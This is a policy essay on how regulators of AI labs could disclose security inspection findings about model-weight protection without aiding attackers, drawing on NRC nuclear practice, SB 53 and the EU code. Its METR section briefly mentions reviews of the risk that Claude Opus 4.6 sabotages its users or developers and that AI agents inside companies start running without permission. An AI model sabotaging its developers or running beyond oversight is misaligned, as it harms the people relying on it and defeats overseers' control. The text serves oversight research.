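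On-site inspection protects the most sensitive details best, because the regulator never holds them. But without documents, the regulator may struggle to prove in court what its inspectors saw. To address this, the lab could keep the full report and the regulator could keep a hash of it, which would reveal any later change. The regulator would also need a short list of entries such as "weakness 14, serious, repair due 1 March" so that it could follow up on late repairs. Someone who stole the list would not learn how to break in. A third party could hold a second, sealed copy of the full report in case the lab lost its own.

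The chemical plants' assessments and plans were legally protected as Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. This kind of protection can keep documents out of public-records requests and lets the government punish officials who leak them, but it doesn't stop foreign hackers. It could still make labs more willing to share information, as confidentiality does for breach reports.

A pass-or-fail result reveals the least about how to break in, but with only about five frontier labs, a single published failure would show thieves which lab was weakest. Keeping failures secret until the lab had fixed the problems wouldn't help much if the regulator announced passes immediately, because anyone could work out which lab was missing.

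### What the NRC publishes about nuclear plants

For decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to decide how much to publish about security at nuclear plants. Before September 2001, most information about plants' security performance was public (NRC, 2008). In November 2004, the commissioners decided to withhold the details of security findings, according to the NRC's *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors*. Since May 2006, the NRC has published the cover letters of security inspection reports but not the details of the findings.

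The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now discloses whether a nuclear plant's security findings were green, the mildest grade, or "greater than green", which covers everything from low-to-moderate to high significance. It withholds the details so that attackers cannot learn of a plant's vulnerabilities.

In 2008 the NRC's staff proposed telling the public more. Borchardt (2008), in *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, set out a test for releasing security information about a plant. The NRC would release it only if:

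- it did not reveal a vulnerability at that plant or at plants in general
- it could not help anyone plan or carry out an attack
- the plant had already corrected the problem or adequately compensated for it.

Under the staff's preferred option, the public would learn which plants had security findings, what area of security each finding concerned, how serious it was and whether it came from a mock attack. The staff also considered publishing redacted inspection reports. They estimated that this would take the equivalent of 3.2 full-time employees a year, which is a small number for a whole industry, but they expected the redacted reports to add little.

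A regulator of AI labs could use the same test. A notice that a lab had taken 200 days to remove unnecessary access to its weights would be safe to publish after the fix, and the public would learn a lot from it about the lab's effort.

### When secrecy hides weak security

The NRC's rules also show how easily the grounds for secrecy can expand. According to Borchardt, the agency used to withhold information that would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit". In 2004 the commissioners widened this to anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to an attacker. Almost any fact about a plant's security could meet the second standard, including that its guards had performed badly.

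An NRC task force also examined the "mosaic" principle, under which an agency may sometimes withhold facts that are harmless on their own because an attacker could combine them. The concern is reasonable, since the name of a lab's software supplier and the date of its last update could together reveal an unpatched flaw. But an official who wanted to avoid embarrassment could make the same argument about nearly any document.

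The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2008), a watchdog group, accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of "hiding behind 9/11" to avoid informing the public. Members of the public told NRC staff that they learned about security at their local plant only from the news or rumours. The industry's Nuclear Energy Institute replied that the agency was already very open and struck a reasonable balance.

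The staff's own proposal is the best evidence on this question. They concluded that the NRC could release considerably more without revealing a vulnerability or helping an attacker, which means the NRC was withholding more than security required. Officials may have been protecting themselves or just being cautious, and outsiders can't tell which unless someone independent sees what the agency withheld.

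### METR's check on redactions

METR has tried such a check with AI labs. METR (2025) read both redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented publicly on the company's redaction decisions. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but judged several supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. A reviewer with access to secrets can therefore still disagree with the company in public.

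METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the idea to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. It concerned the danger that AI agents working inside the companies might start running without permission, so it is evidence about how to handle secrets, not about how well the labs protect their weights. The process had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
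2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have the rest removed or made anonymous.
4. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication.

The public report opens with a "redaction summary statement" in which METR says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from omissions the report explicitly notes. This is more useful than redactions alone because it helps readers judge whether the missing material matters. Anthropic's August risk report had no such statement from an outsider, so readers have no independent view on whether the six hidden caveats about its security controls are trivial.

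METR acknowledged weaknesses in its pilot. It decided which redactions were important enough to mention, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting them because it wanted to keep good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Each company could also withdraw before approving the release of its information, without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing its private report.

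These compromises probably helped persuade four competitors to take part in a voluntary exercise. A regulator that could compel labs to cooperate would not need to let them withdraw silently. It could also appoint the person who checks the redactions. That person would need to understand network security as well as AI models.

### Redaction rights in California and Europe

Under California's SB 53, developers may redact the safety documents they must publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

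Requiring developers to explain their redactions is better than allowing unexplained gaps. A developer could write, for example, that it had redacted the description of a known weakness in its two-person rule because the details would help an intruder. Readers would then know which control had the problem. But the developer could argue that even naming the control would help an attacker, and the act doesn't require anyone outside the company to check. The act also doesn't require the company to send the state the unredacted version, so officials would have to know enough to ask for it.

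The EU's code of practice (European Commission, 2025) has signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike SB 53, the code's publication rule doesn't require them to describe each removal.

The code gives the regulator more information than it gives the public. Signatories must keep records of how they assess and reduce risks, including the risk of theft, and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could formally request information and access to models. If the office uses these powers, it can see redacted information, but the public would have to trust the office.

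### Briefings and published totals

Legislators can check whether a regulator deserves that trust. In June 2026 the NRC sent its yearly security report to the chairs of five congressional committees and subcommittees, with copies to five members of the other party (NRC, 2026). One enclosure was public. The other contained inspection results withheld from the public, and the NRC asked that only people with a need to know see it. A committee that received similar reports on AI labs could ask why a serious weakness had gone unfixed for a year.

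Members of Congress are busy, however, and few could judge a technical finding without expert staff. They also can't easily warn the public about something they have promised to keep secret. Congressional offices are targets for spies, so the version of the findings they receive should describe how serious the weaknesses are and how long repairs are taking, not how to exploit them.

Published totals let outsiders track changes. The NRC reported both the number of security inspections, which fell from 180 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, and the number of findings. Readers need both because a regulator can make an industry look safer by inspecting it less. For AI labs, the most useful figures would be the number of inspections, the number of serious weaknesses found, the median time to repair them and the number still unrepaired after their deadline.

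With so few labs, even totals can reveal which lab has weaknesses. If a regulator inspected one lab in a quarter and reported three serious weaknesses, everyone who knew about the inspection would know which lab had them. Yearly totals covering all the labs would hide this better. The regulator could then name a lab only if it missed a repair deadline, after giving it a short final period to fix the weakness. The threat of being named would give labs a reason to finish repairs on time, so most of the weaknesses would be fixed and attackers couldn't use them.
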